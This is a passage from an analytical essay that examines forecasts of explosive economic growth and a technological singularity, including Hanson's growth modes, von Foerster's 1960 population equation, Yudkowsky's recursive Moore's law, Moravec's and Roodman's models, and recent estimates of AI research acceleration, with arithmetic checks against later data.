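Hardware was doubling in power every one to two years, which fits the two-year doubling time Finney had mentioned but is far too slow for the forecasts made in 2000. An economy that doubles every year takes 26 years to grow as much as one that doubles every two weeks grows in one year. Hanson's separate model of an economy with machine intelligence also gave doubling times of about a year, though he thought much shorter ones possible. His mechanism is therefore a reason to expect a jump in the growth rate, perhaps a large one, but the two-week figure is based only on the historical ratios.

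### The article of 2008

Hanson combined the trend and the mechanism for a wider audience in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008. He asked which inventions could speed up a whole economy. Most industries account for only a few per cent of output, so even a huge improvement in one adds little to the total. He thought even advanced nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of the American economy. Human labour is different because wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

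Hanson pictured jobs as a landscape and machines as a rising sea. Machines take over the tasks under water and make those on dry land more valuable, which is why automation had so far mostly raised wages. But if many human tasks lie on a plateau, a small further rise floods them all at once. He expected this if the cheapest intelligent machines were uploads, whose relative abilities would resemble those of people.

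Growth would then accelerate for three reasons. Factories can make machine workers faster than parents can raise children, which Hanson thought could double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing. A faster-growing economy would also spend more on improving computers. Hanson did not calculate the combined effect. Quadrupling the growth rate would cut a 15-year doubling time only to about four years, so the other two effects would have to account for most of the acceleration.

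Hanson's article also appears to contain an arithmetic error. He writes that past transitions sped up growth between 60-fold and 250-fold, and that the economy, which now doubles every 15 years, would double in "a week to a month" after a similar transition. Fifteen years is about 5,480 days, and dividing by 250 and by 60 gives 22 and 91 days, or about three weeks to three months.

He did not explain the difference, but he seems to have taken the forecast from the CES version of his paper, in which industry eventually doubles every 6.3 years. Dividing that by 60 and 250 gives 38 and 9 days, close to his figures. In *Phase Shifts*, a summary of the earlier work, Saint-Andre (2004) also starts from a doubling time of about six years and arrives at a week or two.

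The article's date of 2075 supports the same conclusion. Hanson counted ten doublings of the industrial economy so far and expected the next growth mode after sixteen, if industry lasted for as many doublings as the growth of brains had. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take until 2098. In the CES fit, where growth keeps accelerating, they would take until about 2076.

If this is right, the article mixes two fits, though the forecast from either would still be extraordinary. With a 15-year industrial doubling time, the industrial economy grew 60 times as fast as the farming economy, and the forecast should be three weeks to three months. With a doubling time of 6.3 years, it grew 144 times as fast, and the forecast should be about nine to sixteen days.

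Hanson complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the published article also overstated his confidence. It began with him saying "I expect" a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, while his last draft had said that a change "just as dramatic" *may* come. Vinge praised the article for its "spectacular insights" and for leaving most of the weirdness until near the end.

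The economist Arnold Kling (2008) doubted that anybody could build a working copy of a brain, because a brain depends on everything its body has experienced. One of his readers called the whole idea extrapolation with too little thought about the physical forces behind past growth. That criticism applies to the article's estimates of a week and a month, but not to its part on labour, which is about causes.

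### Two transitions and a handful of prehistoric numbers

Hanson's estimate is precise because it rests on three ratios that happen to be close together. One of them compares the brains of animals with the output of hunters, which he warned are not directly comparable. Suppose the speed-ups, measured in doublings, follow a bell curve whose centre and width we estimate from the past. With all three ratios, a standard 95% range for the next doubling time runs from roughly three days to two months. If we drop the animal ratio and use only the two transitions between human economies, the range widens to anything from no speed-up at all to a doubling every hour or two.

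The oldest data are scarce, as are the transitions. In the draft of March 2000, which used population estimates from 1960, the CES fit had two hunting modes, with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years. On 12 April Hanson announced a revision that used the newer population figures and merged the two modes into one. Replacing a few numbers had removed a tenfold jump in the growth rate and raised the speed-up at the start of farming from 143-fold to 246-fold. A future jump of the same size as the one removed would give a doubling time of about seven months.

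AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* judges DeLong's estimates plausible and finds that its conclusions hardly depend on the figures before 10,000 BC. Hanson's conclusions do depend on those figures, because they rely on a ratio that includes the hunting era's doubling time. DeLong has called the numbers in a later long-run table "guesses".

The evidence for the farming era is also weak. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found most premodern growth data extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, a well-known set of population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC is based on one speculative paragraph in an old book. DeLong's series, and therefore Hanson's, relies on population estimates from the same source as that set. When a reader of Overcoming Bias was puzzled that DeLong's chart is flattest during the great age of Greece and Rome, Hanson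 replied that historians disagree about the population of the period. This is a reasonable defense of the chart, but such disagreement also weakens any conclusion that depends on it.

Hanson later proposed his own test of his growth model in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*. He argued that growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, without the sudden "creative explosion" that many archaeologists used to place around 50,000 years ago. He cited new finds as support, such as stone-pointed spears 200,000 years older than expected. A reader hoped he would declare his next test before seeing the data.

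A worse problem is that the finds do not match the model Hanson had fitted. In the CES version, farming replaced hunting sharply, with most of the change occurring within 2,400 years. Hanson's test assumed that the start of farming was about as smooth as the start of industry. Evidence of a very gradual change supports that assumption and counts against the fitted value of *a*.

### Whether history fits a different curve

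Hanson compared his fits with a hyperbolic curve. The best hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, against less than 2% for his own fits. But Hanson's curve has eight adjustable numbers (a starting size and a growth rate for each of three exponentials, plus two CES powers), while a simple hyperbola has at most three. His curve was therefore bound to fit the 54 data points more closely, whether or not history really moves in steps.

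Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made this objection in a comment on Garfinkel's review, and added that a series of three exponentials fits the period after 1500 badly. Hanson had seen that problem in 2000 and introduced the slow CES transition to deal with it. This solves the problem, but it adds one more adjustable number for each transition.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a hyperbolic curve that allows for random shocks. In a comment on Garfinkel's review, he complained that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in the field, had no explicit statistical model of the errors, so nobody could say how much better one curve fit than another. He also knew of no simple theory that produces growth in episodes. Yet his results give Hanson some support. When he fitted his curve to the years up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was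 surprisingly high, with odds of about one in ten under the model. He accepted that growth may well speed up in bursts.

Roodman added that Hanson had stopped too soon. If the next mode doubles output every two weeks and lasts for as many doublings as earlier modes, another jump would follow within months, and the one after that almost at once. A series of ever-shorter steps would reach infinity at a finite date, just as a hyperbola does. Hanson had addressed this in his paper by assuming that the economy would run into fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most. That is sensible, but he had no way to show that the economy would reach the next mode before it hit those limits.

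A more basic complaint is that nobody knows when such an extrapolation is justified. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to Hanson's restatement of his views after ChatGPT, argues that nobody would use the usual length of economic transitions to estimate the damage from a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. People would first work out what the bomb does, then decide whether the economic trend is relevant. Hanson answered in the comments that his critic called the historical rates arbitrary but "offer[s] no other basis for estimating such rates."

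Both have a point. A poor estimate can be better than none, as it was for the forecasts of 2098. But the trend is a guide to the next change only if that change has something in common with farming and industry, and deciding whether it does requires the kind of causal reasoning that the trend was supposed to make unnecessary. Hanson had already loosened his forecast to "the next few centuries" in *AI Risk Again*, the restatement on Overcoming Bias that provoked the exchange. A reader of Overcoming Bias had objected even to "within a century or so", because everyone who heard the prediction would be dead before it could fail.

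### World growth since the forecast

One part of the model can already be tested. In the CES fit, the growth rate should have risen steadily since 2000, with the doubling time falling from about 14 years towards 6.3. Output should therefore have grown by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019. According to Open Philanthropy, it doubled. The simpler sum, with its steady 15-year doubling time, would have given a factor of 2.4.

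The comparison is a little unfair because official statistics leave out DeLong's allowance for better products. His factor of four, spread evenly over two centuries, adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. Adding the same amount after 2000 brings the growth in output to a factor of about 2.3, which is close to the simple sum but still well short of the CES curve.

The gap has since widened. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund projected world growth of 3.2% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026, a pace at which output doubles in about 22 years. The CES fit predicts nearly 6% a year by now, while the IMF's projections come to less than 4% even with the allowance for quality. Another Open Philanthropy analysis finds that growth stopped accelerating around 1900 and links this to falling birth rates, since richer societies no longer turned extra output into extra people with new ideas.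 This counts against Hanson's preferred curve, in which growth is still accelerating today.

American experience also counts against the idea that cheap computing is enough to speed up growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who estimates that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy kept growing at around 2% a year. This fits Hanson's 2008 article, which explains why improving one input brings smaller and smaller gains until machines can replace labour broadly.

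These figures don't test whether the jump will happen. In Hanson's example, the new mode is almost invisible in the statistics a year before it becomes noticeable, and most of his dates for it fall after 2060, so he would expect slow growth in 2026 whether or not a new mode is coming. Slow growth does change the starting point of his calculation. If the economy now doubles every 22 years, a 60- to 250-fold speed-up would cut the doubling time to between about one and four and a half months.

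## Feedback equations that reach infinity at a finite date

In Hanson's account, each jump in the growth rate needs something new to start it, such as farming or uploads. Other forecasters thought steady feedback would be enough. If growth makes further growth faster, a single equation can take a quantity from a slow start to infinity at a date that forecasters can calculate. Yudkowsky's argument for a runaway has this form, and so do several models of population and world output.

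### How feedback produces a date

Suppose a quantity Y, such as world output, grows at the speed

dY/dt = aY<sup>1+b</sup>

where a is a constant. This is Sandberg's growth equation with his φ written as 1 + b. Dividing by Y gives the percentage growth rate, aY<sup>b</sup>. Growth is exponential if b is zero and hyperbolic if b is above zero. When Y doubles, the growth rate also doubles if b is 1, but rises by only about 41% if b is 0.5.

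The easiest way to find the date is to follow Y<sup>−b</sup>, which shrinks as Y grows. By the chain rule of calculus, it changes at the speed

−bY<sup>−b−1</sup> × aY<sup>1+b</sup> = −ab

so it falls steadily, like the water in a tank with a constant leak. It starts at Y<sub>0</sub><sup>−b</sup> and reaches zero after Y<sub>0</sub><sup>−b</sup>/(ab) years, at which point Y is infinite. The initial growth rate g equals aY<sub>0</sub><sup>b</sup>, so the time to infinity is simply

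T = 1/(bg)

At an initial growth rate of 2%, the time to reach infinity is 50 years if b is 1, 100 years if b is 0.5 and 500 years if b is 0.1. Each doubling takes 2<sup>−b</sup> times as long as the last. With b equal to 1, the doublings take 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and infinitely many of them fit into the 50 years.

No real quantity reaches infinity, so something the equation leaves out must become important before that date. Sandberg quotes Johansen and Sornette, who wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". He also criticises growth theorists for choosing equations that cannot reach infinity, because a model that does may still fit well for a long time and break down only near the end.

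If the equation breaks down only shortly before the date of the infinity, the forecast is hardly affected. With b equal to 1 and 2% initial growth, Y reaches a thousand times its starting size after 49.95 years and infinity after 50, so a forecaster who cares only about thousandfold growth can use the date of the infinity. The most famous equation of this kind broke down early, which ruined its forecast.

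### The population equation of 1960

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetics researcher at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an equation for world population in *Science*. They suspected that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger population might overcome more of the dangers around it and grow faster, whereas fruit flies in a jar stop multiplying as they crowd each other. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. The best value of the exponent b was almost exactly 1, which makes population roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left before the equation reaches infinity.

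In von Foerster's equation, the population reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The exact day was partly a joke, since it was also his birthday, as Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out. The date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

| Start of year | Population by the equation (billions) | Approximate actual population (billions) |
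|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For three decades the real population was above the curve. A 1987 follow-up in Science, which Umpleby lists on his website, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead at the halfway point in 1994, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says it began to fall behind in about 1993. The predicted and real figures were so close in those years that the disagreement means little.

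The growth rate had peaked much earlier. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts the peak at 2.1% in 1968, while the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates it to the early 1960s in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, chose 1970 and asked in brackets whether the peak was only "preliminary". Growth has not exceeded that peak so far. By 1994 the equation required growth of 3% a year, and the real rate was about half that. Population had risen above the curve while it was growing faster than the equation required, and the curve took about 25 years to catch up, so the total alone would have revealed the slowdown only after that delay.

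The cause was a fall in births. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) attributes it to family planning, better access to contraception, women's education and careers, the cost of raising children in cities, and lower child mortality, which meant parents needed fewer births. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and his students had recommended cutting it by about half. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, reads their article as an argument that humanity should regulate its numbers.

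A later model by the economist Michael Kremer helps show which part of the feedback failed. As Sandberg describes it, Kremer assumed that income per person stays at subsistence level, so extra output soon becomes extra people, and that technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people who might have ideas. Together these assumptions give b = 1. More people may well have kept producing more ideas after 1970, but richer parents stopped having more children. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose essay Nautilus summarises, thinks von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. Birchenall calculates that somebody in 200 BC who extended the Neolithic trend would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

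### Yudkowsky's recursive Moore's law

Yudkowsky applied the same kind of feedback to computer design. In the version of his essay that Hanson quoted in 1998, if computers keep improving at the old rate, they reach human equivalence around 2035. They then take over the research, and each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the whole series lasts four years.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the intervals halve. If the first interval lasts two years and each later one is q times as long as the one before, the total is 2/(1 − q) years, provided q is below 1.

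| Ratio q | First three doublings (years) | Time to infinity | Computer speed after 10 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 years | – |
| 0.9 | 2, 1.8, 1.62 | 20 years | about 96 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | never | 32 |
| 1.1 | 2, 2.2, 2.42 | never | about 19 |

At a ratio of 1, progress is exponential, and above 1 it slows down, even though computers are still designing their own successors. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* describes a model from Bostrom's 2014 book in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.58.

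The ratio depends on how much more work each doubling takes than the last. Researchers who think twice as fast need half the time for the same work, but the next doubling may take more work. If it takes 1.8 times as much, the ratio is 1.8/2, or 0.9. Yudkowsky assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of work.

### Hanson's objections and Sullivan's question

On 17 September 1998, Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person on the list willing to defend "explosive growth", and asked him for a concisely stated theory. The next day Hanson told him that a technical argument needed precise meanings for "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining". He then called the Moore's law passage the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth.

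Hanson was unsure whose computing power was supposed to set the pace. If it was all of humanity's, the историcal record did not fit, because the human population grew greatly over a long period in which computer hardware did not improve at all, and it had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in hardware's doubling time. He also asked why animal brains did not count. If only hardware designers mattered, their numbers had grown over the past half century without a proportional change in doubling times. He doubted that a crowd of computer researchers in 1700 would have achieved much, or that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

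These are good objections to the idea that progress simply follows the number of researchers. They are weaker against Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the researchers become faster. Two engineers working side by side may duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, while one engineer at double speed does everything in order and finishes in half the time. Even in 1700, people thinking a thousand times faster could have done the next 250 years of thinking in three months, although their workshops and experiments would not have kept up.

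Hanson asked whether anyone had figures on the number of hardware researchers. Economists later produced some, which Thorstad uses as evidence against a singularity. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, so the industry needed about 18 times as much research effort to keep Moore's law going. If speed doubled every two years over that period, each doubling took only about 1.14 times as much research as the one before. If the researchers' own speed also doubled each time, each doubling would take 1.14/2, or 0.57, times as long as the one before, and speed would reach infinity after 4.7 years instead of four. The fall in productivity therefore explains why more researchers did not shorten the doubling time, but it would delay the runaway only slightly. The parts of the effort that faster thinking cannot speed up, such as building factories, might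 stop it.

Sullivan raised a different problem in the selection by Finney and colleagues. He pointed out that engineers already used each chip to design the next, and doubted they could build current chips without the previous generation. Computers had been helping to improve computers for decades, and the result was a steady doubling time. He expected computers to take over more of the work, then asked, "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential? I don't see why."

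His question is harder to answer than Hanson's objections, because the record he cites already includes the feedback. The most likely explanation is that people remained the slow part. If an engineer spends half the week running simulations and half thinking about the results, an infinitely fast computer only doubles the engineer's output. Yudkowsky came to a similar view in 2008 in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future and did not believe that Moore's law would then run ten times as fast. So the steady doubling times of the past don't show what would happen if computers replaced the engineers, and they don't support a ratio of one half either.

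### What Yudkowsky defended, and his dates

Yudkowsky answered Hanson the same day. He wrote that the passage was meant to illustrate positive feedback and was "not a technical argument in favor of it". He agreed that it did not describe a plausible situation, because nothing justified an endless series of doublings or the assumption that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still called it pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He meant it to show that once technology can improve intelligence, progress no longer happens at the human rate. He added that positive feedback greatly speeds things up and tends to push them to extremes.

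This does not answer Sullivan. Money in a savings account earns interest on its interest, which is positive feedback, but it grows only exponentially. In the last row of the table, computers improve themselves and progress still slows down. Yudkowsky gave an illustration, but he needed a reason to think that the ratio is below 1.

He thought that with as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a "Manhattan Project", he could build an intelligence with superhuman scientific and technological abilities within five years. With much less computing power, it might take ten. A singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He believed that humanity already had enough resources and had "passed the point of no return in 1996". Nobody gave him a project of that size, so his five- and ten-year estimates have not been directly tested.

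Another version of the recursive argument can already be checked. The blog post *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that computers would match the brain's raw processing power in 2021. The same series of doublings would then have reached infinity in 2025. The largest supercomputers of 2021 did exceed some estimates of the brain's speed, but no computer was doing the work of a hardware engineer, and the series never began. The date of 2035 has not yet arrived. The 14 years between 2021 and 2035 amount to seven doublings at two years each, or a factor of 128 in the starting figures.

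### Moravec's equations

Some months after the debate, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote down the feedback between knowledge and computing. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, uses W for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed. He assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed, so V = e<sup>W</sup>. If people add knowledge at a constant rate without help, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If people keep working and computers also contribute in proportion to their speed, then

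dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(e<sup>−t</sup> − 1)

and V becomes infinite at t = 0.

With a doubling time of two years, there is little warning before the infinity. Thirteen years before it, computers contribute 1% as much as people do, and progress looks like ordinary Moore's law. The figure reaches 10% with seven years left and 100% with only two years left.

Moravec thought that V = e<sup>W</sup> was "surely too optimistic". It assumes that innovations are independent, such as a sorting method that halves the computation a task needs and a circuit design that doubles what a chip can do. In practice, new knowledge makes some old knowledge obsolete, and searching through knowledge takes computing power. He then tried weaker relationships between speed and knowledge. Growth was exponential when speed was proportional to knowledge, but to his surprise it still reached infinity at a finite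 date when speed rose with the square of knowledge.

Ray Kurzweil, the best-known populariser of the singularity, starts from the proportional case in *SingularityisNear Appendix*. He then notes that real computers had improved faster than that, with a doubling time that shrank from three years early in the twentieth century to one year by the time he wrote. The trend did not last. A reader's comment on Paul Christiano's essay *Hyperbolic growth* quotes Intel's later statement that its doublings were taking closer to two and a half years than two.

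Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that any exponent above 1 produces an infinity, and that as the exponent approaches 1, the date moves later but stays finite. This agrees with T = 1/(bg). If computer speed starts by doubling every two years, an exponent of 2 gives infinity in 2.9 years, 1.1 gives it in 29 years, and 1.01 in about 290 years, which is too long to expect the same equation to hold.

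How fast an equation grows early on can therefore matter more than whether it ever reaches infinity. Moravec also tried dx/dt = x(1 + log x), which never becomes infinite. In the same units, it multiplies x by about 200 million in less than nine years, while the equation with an exponent of 1.1, which does reach infinity, multiplies it by about 35 in that time.

All these equations describe computing speed, which may be a poor guide to ability. Princeton CITP shows that the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing power and the programs' efficiency grew exponentially. How strongly this counts against a runaway depends on the rating scale. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, whatever the players' level. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so steady growth in a program's rating means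 exponential growth in its odds of beating a fixed opponent.

### Roodman's model of world output

World output has followed a hyperbolic curve for longer than computers have existed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) models the years from AD 1 to 1973. It has each person's surplus above subsistence grow in proportion to population, so the total surplus grows with the square of population. If population follows von Foerster's curve, with b close to 1, then b is about 0.5 for the surplus.

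Roodman obtained nearly the same value by a different method. In his model, the growth rate of world output depends on output raised to the power b, a small constant for losses such as depreciation, and random shocks. A shock can affect all later output, as an epidemic would have if it had delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. He fitted the model to estimates of world output from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (four million people at $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

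Roodman's preferred estimate of b was 0.55. In simulations starting from output in 2019, half of the futures reached infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way for that date. He had hoped that adding randomness would make the infinity merely possible, but the estimated chance of avoiding it was one in 10<sup>69</sup>. That estimate holds only if the equation is right, and Roodman did not believe that output would really become infinite.

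The date depends on the data he used. Adding estimates from before 10,000 BC moved it to 2041, and using yearly figures after 1950 as well moved it to 2060. When he stopped the series in 2000, he got 2031. The next 19 years of data therefore delayed the predicted infinity by 16 years, so it was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019.

The predicted date kept receding because the economy was not accelerating. Without the random shocks, a curve with b = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and 9% in 2026. Actual growth in 2026 is about 3%, and at that growth rate g, the formula 1/(bg) puts infinity 61 years away, in 2087. Roodman's own test also found that output after 1990 was consistently lower than the model predicted from earlier data.

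Christiano's list of doubling times in *Hyperbolic growth* shows that growth in world output accelerated until about 1975 and has slowed since. The doubling that ended in AD 1000 took 1,000 years, and later ones took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last of them ending in 1975. On average, each took about 0.55 times as long as the one before. Extending that ratio from 1975 would have put infinite output in 1993. In fact, the next doubling took 20 years and the one after that took longer. Christiano still expected acceleration to return, but he had little idea whether it would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

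*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) connects this change with the fall in birth rates. In the models Davidson finds most plausible, described in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, new ideas become harder to find, so even exponential growth requires a growing number of researchers. Growth speeds up only if extra output also produces extra people. AI could restore that link if companies could spend their extra output on more artificial researchers.

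### The ratio in AI research

Whether AI research would run away depends on the same ratio as Yudkowsky's series. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden measure the returns to research by r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They estimated r at about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6.

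Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Each further doubling then requires total effort to rise by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>, so it takes 2<sup>1/r</sup>/2 times as long as the one before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, doubling every 4.6 months. The results below assume that the first automated doubling takes that long and that r stays constant.

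| Returns r | Ratio between intervals | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 | never |
| 1 | 1 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.5 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 1 year |

The range is wide because estimating r requires measuring research effort as well as efficiency. A sixfold gain in efficiency is about 2.6 doublings. If total research effort doubled in the same year, r would be 2.6, but if it grew eightfold, r would be less than 0.9 and there would be no runaway. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The same two assumptions about effort give r values of 3.7 and 1.2. These values probably overstate the effect of research, because cheaper chips also lower prices.

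In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the pace of progress inside Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

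The time needed for a given improvement had therefore halved. Yudkowsky's ratio of one half applies to each doubling, but at sixfold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled between four and five times from the middle of the earlier period to October 2026. This gives a ratio of about 0.86 per doubling. The true ratio may be closer to 1, since METR did not attribute the whole speed-up to AI.

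By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, which suggests a ratio of about 1. The laboratory attributed one new model's unusually high score to extra computing power and investment. If extra resources also helped to keep the index rising steadily, the ratio without them would be above 1. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview that The News International reported in late November. He called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains.

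The two companies may differ, or they may be measuring different things. Either way, their ratios describe research that people and AI systems do together on growing budgets, whereas r describes what would happen once people were no longer involved. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The models there are still like Sullivan's chips, which helped engineers design the next generation without replacing them.

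## What an economy would need for growth to explode

The feedback equations leave out investors, who have to give up consumption today to build tomorrow's machines. How much they will give up depends on the return they expect. In February 1998 Hanson urged the Extropians to start from economists' existing growth models instead of "just making up functional forms". He hoped another Extropian would learn the field before he did, but a month later he had written a paper himself, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), in which he asked what would make the whole economy grow as fast as computing power.

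### Human patience and the return on capital

Hanson defines capital as anything that helps make what people want, from a machine tool to a musician's skill. People can use capital to make products or more capital. His model has eight quantities, and all the rates are yearly.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| g | Growth of consumption per person | 2% |
| n | Growth of population | 1.4% |
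| p | Discount rate, or how much less people value consumption that comes a year later | 3% |
| a | Risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer | 1 |
| r | Market return that investors receive | 5% |
| A | Total return on capital, including what goes to other people | 10% |
| s | Savings, the share of capital that makes more capital | 34% |
| i | "Internality", the share of the total return that the investor keeps | 50% |

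Three equations connect them:

r = p + ag

r = iA

g + n = sA

The first equation describes the supply of capital. People prefer to consume now, and they value an extra meal next year less if they expect to be richer by then. They therefore invest only if the return makes up for both. In the second equation, investors keep only part of what their projects produce, for example because rivals copy their ideas. In the third, total consumption grows faster if capital is more productive or people reinvest more of it. Technology enters through A, the return on the worst project that people still undertake. In Hanson's diagram, this return falls as people save more, because they pick the best projects first.

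The first two equations give A = (p + ag)/i. Putting this into the third gives g + n = s(p + ag)/i, and solving for g gives

g = (sp − in)/(i − as)

Hanson's web page and the journal version both print s(p − n)/(i − as) instead. When a is 1, that formula gives g + n, the growth of total consumption, and so overstates growth per person. The error doesn't change his conclusion, because both formulas go to infinity as s approaches i/a.

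| Savings | Market return | Growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 5% | 2% |
| 45% | 16% | 13% |
| 49% | 80% | 77% |

With Hanson's values, total growth is always 1.6 percentage points (p − n) below the market return. At a return of 5%, total growth is 3.4%, so investors put 68% of their returns into new capital. At a return of 80%, total growth is 78.4%, and they put in 98%. Raising this share from 94% to 98% increases growth far more than raising it from 83% to 94%.

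This gives the economy two modes. In the slow mode, better technology mainly leads people to save more and barely changes the return on investment. In the fast mode, people already reinvest nearly everything they earn, so better technology raises the return, and growth rises with it.

### A straight line to 2150

Hanson took growth rates from historical estimates and used his equations to calculate the market return and the savings ratio s/i, the share of returns that investors reinvest. The ratio does not depend on i, which he set "somewhat arbitrarily" at 50%.

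| Year | Growth per person | Population growth | Market return | Savings ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 13% |
| 1825 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 1905 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 50% |
| 1995 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 68% |

Since 1825 the ratio had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year. At that pace it would reach 100% around 2150, and Hanson thought it possible, "though not obvious", that growth would then explode.

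The date depends on the ratio rising in a straight line to 100%. In the model, the ratio can reach 100% only if the return becomes infinite, so extending the line that far already assumes an explosion. Because the ratio has a ceiling, it could just as well rise more and more slowly. It has also fallen below the line since 1995. With world output growing at about 3.1% a year and population at a little under 1%, Hanson's formula gives about 60% for 2026, while his trend line gives 74%.

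### Why one invention is seldom enough

When a is 1, growth explodes in the model only if three conditions hold. Investment must benefit other people more than it harms them. Savings must come very close to the share of returns that investors keep. The worst project that anyone still funds must have an enormous expected return.

If investors gained at other people's expense, i would be above 1 and savings would have to exceed 100% of capital. People meet the second condition by their own choices once returns are high enough. The third condition is the hard one, because a new technology has to improve almost every kind of investment, including the least attractive.

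Very high returns on a few projects would not make growth explode, because investors race to be first. Suppose a mine on the Moon would return 2% a year if a company opened it in 2040, 5% in 2050 and 30% in 2070, and that whoever arrives first keeps it. If the market return is 5%, some company will go in 2050, since waiting longer means losing to a rival, and nobody earns the 30%. Hanson's example was Microsoft, whose dominance of operating systems brought it very attractive investments. Its competitors had foreseen this and had tried harder to win the earlier race to dominate operating systems. In the slow mode, a technology that investors expect may therefore make a moderate number of projects far more productive without changing growth. The argument is weaker for inventions that surprise investors.

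Bottlenecks are the other obstacle. Most production needs land, energy, specialised workers, machines, distribution and official approval, and improving one of these helps only until another runs short. Even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, consumers would still pay for delivery, which Hanson said made up most of the price. The cost of computers was falling quickly, but the cost of training people who understood both computers and the work they were meant for was not. He concluded that no technology yet invented met his conditions, although many technologies together might do so over a century and a half.

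### More's case for a surge

In his 1998 commentary on Vinge, Max More reached a similar conclusion without equations. He accepted that people would build AI with human-level intelligence, then argued that a singularity would not follow:

1. Human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not made anything smarter than themselves, so human-level AIs need not manage it quickly either.
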